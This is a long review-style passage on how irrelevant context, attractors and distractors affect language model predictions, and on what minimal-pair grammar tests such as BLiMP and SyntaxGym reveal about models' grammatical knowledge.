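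Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may match the prompt to similar sentences in its training text or the recent context, without having learned the fact. They assume that people would ignore a misprime, a lone word with a question mark, but they don't report testing this. A misprime also looks like a suggested answer, so it is a rather odd example of irrelevant text.

Their negation test produced the opposite failure, in which a relevant word had too little effect. BERT completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Its first choices for the plain and negated versions of a sentence should always differ, but in the largest datasets they were the same about half the time.

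To find out whether BERT could learn negation, Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It completed about 90 percent of the training sentences correctly but only 20 percent of new ones. After they trained it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every test sentence correctly. The architecture could therefore represent negation, but it had not learned to do so by filling in gaps.

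### When a related word helps and when it distracts

Any added word changes the input, so part of a drop may have nothing to do with what the word means. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, controlled for this by comparing two added words. People respond faster to "pilot" after "airplane" than after "table", an effect known as priming. Misra and colleagues put each of these words before "I want to become a ___" and measured BERT's surprisal at "pilot":

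facilitation = surprisal after the unrelated word − surprisal after the related word

A positive value means the related word helped. The researchers tested 2,112 sets of words from priming experiments with people, each in 11 sentences that ranged from uninformative ("the last word of this sentence is ___") to highly predictable. The related word helped most in the uninformative sentence and less as the sentences became more informative. In highly predictable sentences, it often did harm.

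For example, BERT predicts "bacon" for the blank in "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast". With the unrelated word "meteorite" before the sentence, "bacon" has a probability of 0.78, or a surprisal of 0.36 bits. With the related word "pork" there instead, "bacon" drops out of the top five predictions, so its probability is at most about 0.03 and its surprisal at least 5 bits. Facilitation, the surprisal after the unrelated word minus the surprisal after the related one, is therefore about −4.7 bits or lower.

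This is not quite an error, because the sentence has no single correct answer and a mention of pork might reasonably change what a reader expects. Priming in people also weakens when the sentence is highly predictable. But the result implies that related words should reduce accuracy most where the context already determines the answer, as in a factual question.

### Sebastian's country

In the misprime test, the facts came from training. Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, asked whether models could use a new fact from the prompt itself, about a person who does not exist:

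Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___

To name the right capital, a model needs a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a prompt that indicates which country is relevant. Pandia and Ettinger used only prompts that every model completed correctly, so that missing world knowledge could not explain later errors. There were 22 such prompts: six about capitals, six about what people in certain trades sell, six about the countries of famous monuments and four about scoring in sports.

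From these they generated 40,928 test items and ran them on eight models with 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters. Two were versions of BERT, and two were versions of RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on more text. Four were versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's left-to-right model from 2019.

The attractors were other countries (the background type), other capitals (the target type) or unrelated facts. They described either other people or Sebastian himself. With two attractors, these are the words that follow "Sebastian lives in France":

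| Attractor | Several people | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Background type | Rowan lives in Indonesia, and Daniel lives in Chile | and has visited Indonesia and Chile |
| Target type | Rowan lives in Jakarta, and Daniel lives in Santiago | and has visited Jakarta and Santiago |
| Unrelated | Rowan drives a car, and Daniel writes poetry | drives a car, and writes poetry |

The answer is "Paris" in every version. Pandia and Ettinger used from zero to three attractors and scored the models on the closed set of six capitals. Since "Paris" can lose a lot of probability and still come first, they also calculated

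relative probability = P(w | c_attr) / P(w | c_base)

where w is the correct answer, c_attr the context with attractors and c_base the original context. If "Paris" fell from 0.6 to 0.15 but stayed ahead of the other capitals, its accuracy score would not change, but its relative probability would be 0.25.

A single related attractor clearly reduced accuracy, even for RoBERTa-large, the least affected model, and sharply lowered relative probability. Adding a second and third attractor made little further difference, and a couple of models recovered some accuracy. Pandia and Ettinger speculate that models learn to pay less attention to lists. Other countries and other capitals had similar effects as attractors.

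Unrelated attractors left accuracy very high. They lowered the probability of the correct answer gradually, a little more with each one added.

### Where the attractor stands

Pandia and Ettinger then moved the attractors and changed which person the question was about:

| Position of the attractor | Example | Question about | Effect of one attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the key fact | Sebastian lives in France, and Rowan lives in Indonesia. | Sebastian | Sharp drop |
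| Between the person and the key fact | Daniel knows that Jack lives in Beijing and he himself lives in Chile. | Daniel | Sharp drop |
| Before the person | Sebastian lives in France, and Rowan lives in Indonesia. | Rowan | Much smaller, except in the smallest GPT-2 |

There were exceptions when the attractor stood between the person and the fact. RoBERTa-large did better than before, while the second-smallest GPT-2 did very poorly.

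A tendency to choose the last place mentioned would explain the results for Sebastian and Rowan, but not for Daniel, whose country comes last. A tendency to choose the first place after the person's name would explain the results for Daniel and Rowan, but would give the right answer for Sebastian. All three results make sense if models treat every place mentioned after the name as a possible answer. Pandia and Ettinger similarly suggest that models link a name mainly to the words after it, which usually works because descriptions tend to follow names.

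The questions about Sebastian and Rowan use the same context, so together they could test whether a model is consistent. However, Pandia and Ettinger scored the two arrangements separately, so their results do not show how often a model got both questions right.

### Does the drop mean that models rely on superficial cues?

Pandia and Ettinger conclude that much of the models' predictions are driven by superficial cues, mainly similarity of meaning and word position, rather than by a robust representation of what the context says. One objection is that they selected prompts that every model had passed, so accuracy could only fall. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of passing any wording of a question. If a researcher keeps only the wordings it passed, its accuracy starts at 100 percent and drops to 70 percent on new wordings, even if they contain nothing distracting.

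However, the unrelated attractors control for this selection. Accuracy stayed high when they were added to the same selected prompts, so selection cannot explain the sharp drop with related attractors. Selection matters more for the misprimes. In the Wikidata set, BERT lost 22 percent of its correct answers when a random word was added and 60 percent when its own next-best answer was added, so more than a third of the larger loss may not depend on which word was added.

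The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because all 40,928 test items are variations on the same 22 facts. They are good for comparing arrangements of the same material but less informative about other kinds of facts.

"Superficial" may not be quite the right word for the failure either. A model that answers "Jakarta" after reading "Indonesia" has to connect the country to its capital, not just copy a recent word. Pandia and Ettinger do not report which wrong capitals the models preferred, but mentioning other countries did about as much harm as mentioning other capitals. The models may therefore have known the capitals but failed to work out whose country the question was about.

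People make similar mistakes. Pandia and Ettinger cite experiments in which irrelevant parts of a sentence interfered with human comprehension, depending on their meaning and grammatical role. But people make many more agreement errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, while the LSTM in Linzen and colleagues' main test showed only a slight difference.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) measured human performance on a task closer to Sebastian's. Forty-eight people read short stories in which characters moved objects around, then said where one of the objects was. Of their free answers, 87.2 percent were correct with one object in one place, and 65.0 percent with three objects moving among three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

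The participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, so their scores do not show how well they would do with the text in front of them. Still, we would not conclude from their errors that they failed to understand the stories. A drop in accuracy shows that something interferes with using a fact, but the fact may still be represented.

The differences between models also suggest that resistance to attractors is a matter of degree. Larger models mostly resisted them better than smaller ones of the same family, and Pandia and Ettinger think that additional training text also helped RoBERTa-large.

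### What an irrelevant word does inside a model

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied why irrelevant words have any effect. They found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the context, even a random one. They call this effect contextual entrainment. The increase is often between tenfold and a hundredfold, but from a very low base. Even a hundredfold increase only takes a word from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which rarely changes the answer. A plausible wrong answer starts with a much higher probability, which may be why related attractors have a larger effect.

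Related text can also help a model give the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of ___" with words like "love" and "football". Its top answers included "Spanish" when the same prompt followed a sentence giving Russian as the primary language in Russia.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, show both effects with the prompt "The capital of Germany is ___". They measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", the score that a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities:

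| Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other scores stayed the same, a change of −2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth of their original value. The sentence about France helps here, although mentioning another country hurts in the Sebastian test. This may be because the prompt here names Germany, so the model does not have to work out which country is meant, and the extra sentence serves as an example of the task.

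Kukreja and colleagues also found that the irrelevant text barely changed how the early layers added information associated with Germany to the model's representation of it, but the model still predicted "Berlin" less strongly at the end of the prompt. They traced part of the loss to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. A worse answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the underlying fact.

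### Linking people to facts in current models

Models have become much better at keeping track of where people and things are. In the story test, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level of complexity, including stories with four objects and four places, which the human participants never saw. Pythia, a family of research models, reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, though like the other smaller models it did worse on more complex stories. The results held up when Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words, which rules out familiar associations between objects and places as an explanation.

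A Pythia model of that size is about as large as the BERT and RoBERTa models that a single attractor disrupted. But the stories state each location directly, while the question about Sebastian also requires the model to recall a country's capital.

Pandia and Ettinger could not tell whether their models linked people to facts at all, but newer models evidently do. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarises evidence that these models tag each entity with its place in the order of mention and use the tag to retrieve the associated fact. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that this method becomes unreliable as entities are added, and proposes that models also use the queried name or a direct pointer to the answer.

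Models can still fail to make these links in harder sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, wrote sentences in which one word completes two statements, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, a model should answer "drinks". GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model they tried struggled with this task, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled it.

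Earlier facts can also interfere when there are many of them. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), a prompt gives the same item a series of different values, and the model has to report the latest. The older values interfere more as they accumulate, much as old memories interfere with new ones in people. Telling a model to forget the earlier values of a particular item made the interference worse.

### Irrelevant text in harder tasks

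In reasoning tests, the effect of irrelevant text on accuracy depends on whether it competes with what the model needs to solve the problem. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, separately varied the number of distractors and their similarity to the problem, using five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Similar distractors did not reduce accuracy when names in the question identified the relevant chain of facts, roughly as in the Sebastian example. They reduced accuracy in maths problems, and especially in analogies, where they suggested a competing rule.

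*QMFOL* (2026), a logic benchmark, separates the effect of competing, irrelevant rules from the effect of longer text. It added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each problem. Accuracy fell from 99.65 to 98.78 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 85.94 to 76.56 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell by 26 points for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Making the text longer without adding such rules lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only about one point.

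Models vary considerably in how well they resist irrelevant text, and neither size nor reasoning training reliably predicts this. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B still scored perfectly with 128, while DeepSeek-R1-14B, a larger reasoning model, fell to 65 percent with 64.

Models have improved similarly on school maths problems. Earlier studies found that irrelevant sentences could make models answer incorrectly, and in one study, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) repeated such tests with newer models and found that irrelevant context made performance collapse in GPT-4o-mini but not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

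Scores drop more when the distractor resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 datasets that included reasoning, document search and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with distractors written to resemble each question.

The average hides large differences between datasets, however. With the question-like distractors, Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one document-search dataset, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a few low scores can pull down sharply.

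### Stable averages and changing answers

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. They asked each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, and calculated the change in accuracy for each question, Δᵢ. Their measure of instability ignores the direction of the change:

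instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

If one question rises from 50 to 80 percent and another falls from 80 to 50, the average does not change but the instability is 30 points. These are results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with reasoning switched off. The last two columns exclude the variation expected from repeated sampling:

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
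|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The nonsense made some questions harder and others easier, and the affected questions were mostly different for each model. Experiments that start only with questions the model answers correctly, like those on Sebastian and the misprimes, can detect only the harmful effects.

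The made-up words had no meaning and suggested no rival answer, so competition between related words cannot explain these changes. Even ten tokens had some effect. Performance was somewhat more likely to change on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, but the inconsistency did not predict whether performance would get better or worse.

Reasoning made both models' answers more stable. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work through its answers step by step, instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 became much steadier with a low level of reasoning, but raising the level from medium to high did not reduce its worst drops. At the high setting, its calculation errors had largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

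Lee and colleagues report the opposite trend for question-like distractors, with accuracy falling as models reasoned longer. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model recover from meaningless text but gives it more chances to use a plausible distractor in its argument. Harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning, in which case difficulty would explain part of the drop in accuracy.

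## What do minimal pairs of sentences show about grammar?

The agreement tests with attractors belong to a larger family of experiments on grammar. Most of them use minimal pairs, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, without having to answer any question about grammar. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) introduced the name for this method and applied it to agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever", which usually need a negative context.

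### One pair, word by word

A left-to-right model builds up the log-probability of a sentence one word at a time:

log₂ P(sentence) = log₂ p(w₁) + log₂ p(w₂ | w₁) + log₂ p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

With invented numbers, a pair about keys might come out like this:

| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −31.0 | −31.0 |
| are / is | −2.0 | −3.2 |
| on the table | −6.0 | −6.3 |
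| Total | −39.0 | −40.5 |

The model passes by 1.5 bits, which makes the grammatical sentence about 2.8 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. The first row is the same in both columns, so it doesn't affect the result. A sentence about heirlooms in a sarcophagus would have a much lower total, but so would its ungrammatical version. Length doesn't affect the result either, because both sentences have nine words.

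Comparing the two sentences does not cancel out the frequency of the changed word. Suppose a model ignores the subject and always gives "is" −2.0 and "are" −3.2. It fails the pair above but passes "The key to the cabinets is/are on the table". It would score 100 percent on a test with only singular subjects, a risk that Marvin and Linzen point out. If the test used both singular and plural subjects, the model's paired accuracy would be zero.

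### BLiMP

The most widely used collection of minimal pairs is *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. For each set, linguists wrote a template, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items labelled with their grammatical properties.

Twenty people then judged five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individuals did so 88.6 percent of the time. These are some of the scores for GPT-2 and for individual people, in percent, where guessing would give 50:

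| Phenomenon | Example (right / wrong) | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
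| All 12 phenomena | | 81.5 | 88.6 |

A model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2 percent overall, so neighbouring words alone are not enough for most of the test.

A good score on one set can still be misleading. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical because "what" is the object of "find", while "Brett knew that many waiters find" lacks an object. Other sets include the object, so "that" is right and "what" is wrong. All the models more or less succeeded when "that" was right and failed when "what" was right. A fixed preference for "that" would produce this pattern. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against concluding from a single set that a model has learned a grammatical concept.

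They also compared three ways of scoring. The first scores the whole sentence, so a model could prefer "The cats are numerous" to "The cats is numerous" even if it had predicted the wrong verb, because "numerous" is far more likely after "are" than after "is". The second scores only the verb. The third keeps the verb fixed and changes the subject, comparing the probability of "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats", which removes the effect of the verb's own frequency. The three methods gave similar averages but differed on some phenomena.

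### Several predictions for one item

In a stricter design, each item comes with several predictions, all of which must hold. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 suites of this kind, now known as SyntaxGym. Most suites have 20 to 30 items, each with several versions. The researchers measure surprisal at one critical place rather than over the whole sentence.

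One suite uses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". They should stumble less if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", since "forgotten" cannot be a main verb here, or if the sentence begins "The child who was kicked". With "who was" in place, the choice between "kicked" and "forgotten" should matter less. Here are invented surprisals at "found", in bits, for two models:

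| Beginning of the sentence | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. The child kicked in the chaos | 14 | 14 |
| B. The child forgotten in the chaos | 10 | 11 |
| C. The child who was kicked in the chaos | 8 | 9 |
| D. The child who was forgotten in the chaos | 7 | 6 |

To pass, a model must satisfy three inequalities:

B < A, C < A, and A − B > C − D

Model 1 passes, because "forgotten" helps by 4 bits without "who was" and by only 1 bit with it. Model 2 satisfies the first two inequalities but fails the third, because "forgotten" helps by 3 bits in both cases. It may simply associate forgotten things with finding them. Comparing only A with B would have suggested that both models had learned the grammar.

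Guessing succeeds about 25 percent of the time across the suites, compared with 50 percent for single pairs. The largest GPT-2 did best, scoring more than twice as high as the weakest neural model. In five suites, inserting irrelevant phrases before the critical word did not affect the largest GPT-2's near-perfect scores. Among the other neural models, lower perplexity did not reliably go with better grammar, so measuring how well a model predicts text in general is a poor substitute for these tests.

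Linked versions of a sentence can also cancel out the effect of word frequency. Mandarin requires a classifier between a number and a noun, and different nouns take different classifiers. In *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) paired the nouns for "song" and "album" with each other's classifiers as well as their own, giving two correct phrases and two incorrect ones. Each noun and each classifier occurs once in a correct phrase and once in an incorrect one, so a model that favours a particular noun gets no overall advantage. They also chose nouns of similar frequency and wrote the sentences by hand to keep them natural.

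The two sentences in a minimal pair must match closely, which limits what researchers can test. Construction grammar studies patterns such as "The more papers we write, the more fun we have", and *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) notes that some constructions have no close ungrammatical counterpart.

### The same rule with a thousand verbs

Agreement tests usually rely on a handful of verbs, although the rule applies to every verb. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) tested models on a much longer list. They began with 3,562 verbs and kept those whose singular and plural forms were each a single token, which left 980 for one version of BERT and 1,265 for GPT-2.

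They calculated two scores. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable, and it measures systematicity. The model-weighted score measures likely behaviour:

model-weighted score = (total probability of correct forms) / (total probability of correct and incorrect forms)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. The model scores 1 on a test that uses only the verb "be". The equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model prefers the correct form for only one of the two verbs. The model-weighted score is 0.7, because a verb drawn from this distribution is correct 70 percent of the time.

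For the larger BERT and the largest GPT-2, the results were:

| Sentences | BERT: usual verbs | BERT: equally weighted | BERT: model-weighted | GPT-2: usual verbs | GPT-2: equally weighted | GPT-2: model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Verb in an embedded clause | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Phrase between subject and verb | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
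| BLiMP | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The verbs usually used in minimal pairs make models look more systematic than they are. Accuracy was lowest on verbs that the model gave a low probability in the sentence. The usual verbs can also make a model look less systematic than it is. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT incorrectly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", but its most probable verbs included "meets", "encounters" and "sees", which are all correctly conjugated.

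Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Newman and colleagues note that GPT-2 is given only the words before the verb, and that "The officer experience" could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming". BERT is also given the full stop after the gap, which normally rules out reading "experience" as a noun. But in an embedded clause, as in "The bankers knew the officer experience", that reading is possible even with the full stop. This may partly explain why embedded clauses have the lowest equally weighted scores. It cannot explain BERT's ten-point drop when a phrase separates the subject from the verb.

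Someone who wants fluent text can rely on the model-weighted score, since the model will rarely produce the verbs it gets wrong. But someone claiming that the model has learned the agreement rule needs the equally weighted score.

### Rare words and current scores

BLiMP's vocabulary consists mostly of common words, and Algayres and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, found it unsuitable for studying rare ones. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, generated all 67 sets again at three levels of word frequency. The common words occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones only about 2 to 16 times per hundred million. A typical very rare pair is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". Some of the accuracy scores, in percent, were:

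| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

Sentences with rarer words were less probable, but accuracy fell by less than three points in every model. The pairing therefore largely controlled for word rarity, because rare words lowered the probability of both sentences while mostly preserving the difference between them.

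The average combines different results for different kinds of grammar. From common to very rare words, the median change was a gain of 0.4 points for contrasts in word form, which include agreement, a loss of 2.7 points for syntax and a loss of 2.8 points for semantics. The clearest losses came on contrasts that depend on the properties of a particular word. For example, "were lolled by" is wrong because "loll" takes no object. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected systematicity in syntax but not in vocabulary, so by their standard such a gap is not a serious failure. The stable results for agreement are better evidence of a general rule.

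These results are more favourable than those of Newman and colleagues, perhaps because the models are newer. The tests also differ, since White and Arase chose rare words that suited the template, whereas Newman and colleagues put every verb on their list into every sentence, however odd the result.

However, the overall scores are puzzling. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 families score below the 81.5 percent that GPT-2 achieved on the original BLiMP, and Llama's score barely improves with nearly nine times as many parameters. Language models are unlikely to have got worse at grammar since 2019. The new sentences may be harder, and automatic generation may produce some pairs without a clear contrast, which would lower every model's score. An accuracy of 78 percent is difficult to interpret without a human score on the same sentences.

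Templates cause problems in the original BLiMP as well. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged implausible examples such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair would be equally implausible. That argument addresses implausibility better than it addresses low diversity, because a thousand pairs from one template test a rule with many words but in few kinds of sentence.

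Small models' scores depend heavily on the choice of test. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared models trained on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. The best reached 81 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. GPT-2 needed several billion words to reach a similar score. But on PoSH-Bench, a set of pairs built around rarer constructions, a model with GPT-2's design trained on 10 million words scored only 65 percent overall and barely above chance on question formation.

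Even a score of 86 percent is close to human performance on only one of the two measures. It is about three points below the average individual's score and ten points below the majority vote's. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority vote may be the fairer comparison, since each person judged only 335 pairs, while a model judges 67,000.

### Other sentences in front of the pair

Most tests present each sentence alone, although language models learn from long passages. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, put up to about 1,000 tokens of other text in front of both members of a pair. They tested GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The largest changes in accuracy on BLiMP were:

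| Text before the pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | No significant change |
| Grammatical sentences from the same set | Gain of up to 20 points |
| Ungrammatical sentences from other sets | Loss of up to 20 points |
| Ungrammatical sentences from the same set | Loss of more than 70 points |

The scores are therefore robust to unrelated text, but not to a passage that repeatedly breaks the rule under test. After dozens of sentences like "The cats annoys Tim", a model assigns more probability to another verb with the wrong ending. The largest OPT model's scores fell the most.

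The models could still tell the two sentences apart despite the 70-point loss. A model that could not would score about 50 percent, and these models scored far below that. To choose the ungrammatical sentence so consistently, a model has to detect the difference and follow the pattern in the passage. Shared words and similar sentence structure explained little of the effect, which supports the view that the models detected the violation itself. A low score in this experiment therefore reflects what the model expects to come next given the surrounding sentences, rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

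Sinha and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the Wikipedia result. They used only grammatical Wikipedia sentences, and grammatical text generally had weaker effects, so ungrammatical sentences on unrelated topics might have done some harm.

### Invented words

Warstadt and colleagues suggest using invented words as a further check on whether a model has learned a rule in general or only for familiar words. An English speaker who doesn't know what "blicket" or "wug" means can still tell from the words "all", "some" and "don't" that "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug".

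In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) tested this with an artificial language. They trained four kinds of neural network from scratch to identify which of seven logical relations held between two sentences. The nouns and verbs came in blocks of six each, so the smaller training set, with 20 blocks, had 120 nouns and 120 verbs. Function words like "all" and "not" occurred with every block and always meant the same thing. At test time, the researchers introduced new nouns and verbs but kept the same function words.

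They ran three tests. The first took a pair that the network had labelled correctly and changed one function word, such as "all" to "some", so that the correct label changed too. The second used pairs whose nouns and verbs were identical, which a network can label correctly without any information about what those words mean. The third swapped the order of two sentences that the network had labelled correctly. A network that has learned how the sentences in "All blickets wug; all red blickets wug" relate should also label the reversed pair correctly.

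With the smaller training set, these were the percentages for new combinations of known words and, in the last two columns, for contradictory sentences with new words:

| Network | Known words | Identical nouns and verbs | Still correct after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (GRU) | 95.1 | 55.7 | 63.0 |
| Convolutional | 95.4 | 73.3 | 63.4 |
| Self-attentive | 93.1 | 23.7 | 66.9 |
| InferSent | 96.0 | 90.7 | 57.2 |

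The four networks would have scored almost equally, and very highly, on a standard test of unseen sentences. Their performance on new words varied widely and also depended on which new words the researchers used, even though every block posed the same logical problems. Most other relations were much easier, and swapping the order of equivalent sentences never caused an error.

Training on about nine times as much data raised the scores for identical nouns and verbs to between 74 and 86 percent, except for InferSent's, which fell by five points. The scores after swapping also rose, to between 66 and 84 percent. More variety helped, but it did not make the networks systematic.

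The networks were at a disadvantage because each new word was a random, untrained vector, whereas a language model can usually draw on an unfamiliar word's spelling and the text around it. Goodwin and colleagues checked that the new vectors resembled the trained ones in length and distribution, so the failures don't seem to come from obviously abnormal inputs. Contradictions may also have been scarce in the training data, since the seven relations were not equally common. The experiment is weak evidence about pretrained language models, but it shows that a network can score 95 percent on new sentences without learning a stable meaning for "all" and "not".

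### Probability and grammaticality

Researchers can disagree about what a minimal-pair score measures even when the pairs are perfectly controlled. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a sentence that is improbable but grammatical. Critics of minimal pairs build on this distinction between probability and grammaticality. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in text, so a model trained to predict text will give them low probabilities whether or not it represents grammar separately. Katzir argued in 2023 that the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. Li and Kim report that Katzir also gave examples where a model prefers a likely but ungrammatical continuation. The same year, Dentella and colleagues asked models directly for judgements and reached similarly sceptical conclusions.

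Leivada and colleagues added in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. If probability reflected grammar, they argued, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply with a model of how text comes about. A speaker has a message m, with probability P(m), and usually expresses it grammatically. With a small probability ε the speaker makes an error, which can take any of K forms. If no other message is likely to have produced either sentence, the two probabilities are approximately:

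P(grammatical) ≈ P(m)·(1 − ε)

P(ungrammatical) ≈ P(m)·ε·(1 − ε)/K

Dividing the probability of the grammatical sentence by that of the ungrammatical one gives K/ε. The term for the message cancels, so the ratio depends only on the error. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable, an advantage of about 13 bits.

The same numbers show why a threshold fails. Suppose a common message has a log-probability of −30 and an unusual one has −60. The ungrammatical version of the common message then has a log-probability of about −43, well above the grammatical version of the unusual one. No threshold can classify both sentences correctly, even though the model behind these numbers penalises every error by the same amount.

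The argument also shows that a difference of one word does not guarantee a fair pair. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". "The moon emerge" is one letter away from "The moon emerges", and people have more reason to talk about one moon than several. A fair pair would express the same message in both sentences, as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" do.

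Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and confirmed them on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. First, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated. Second, the difference between those probabilities should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Third, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from different pairs should overlap in probability.

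Of these predictions, the match with human judgements is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it concerns the part of the probability that remains after the message shared by both sentences cancels out. Two nearly identical sentences would have similar probabilities under almost any language model, including one with little grammar. Overlap between unrelated sentences counters the argument about thresholds, but it would also occur if the critics were right.

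A language model assigns a probability to each sentence in a minimal pair separately. The researcher needs the second sentence to separate the effect of grammar from that of the message. The objection that people can judge a sentence without a comparison is therefore weaker than it sounds.

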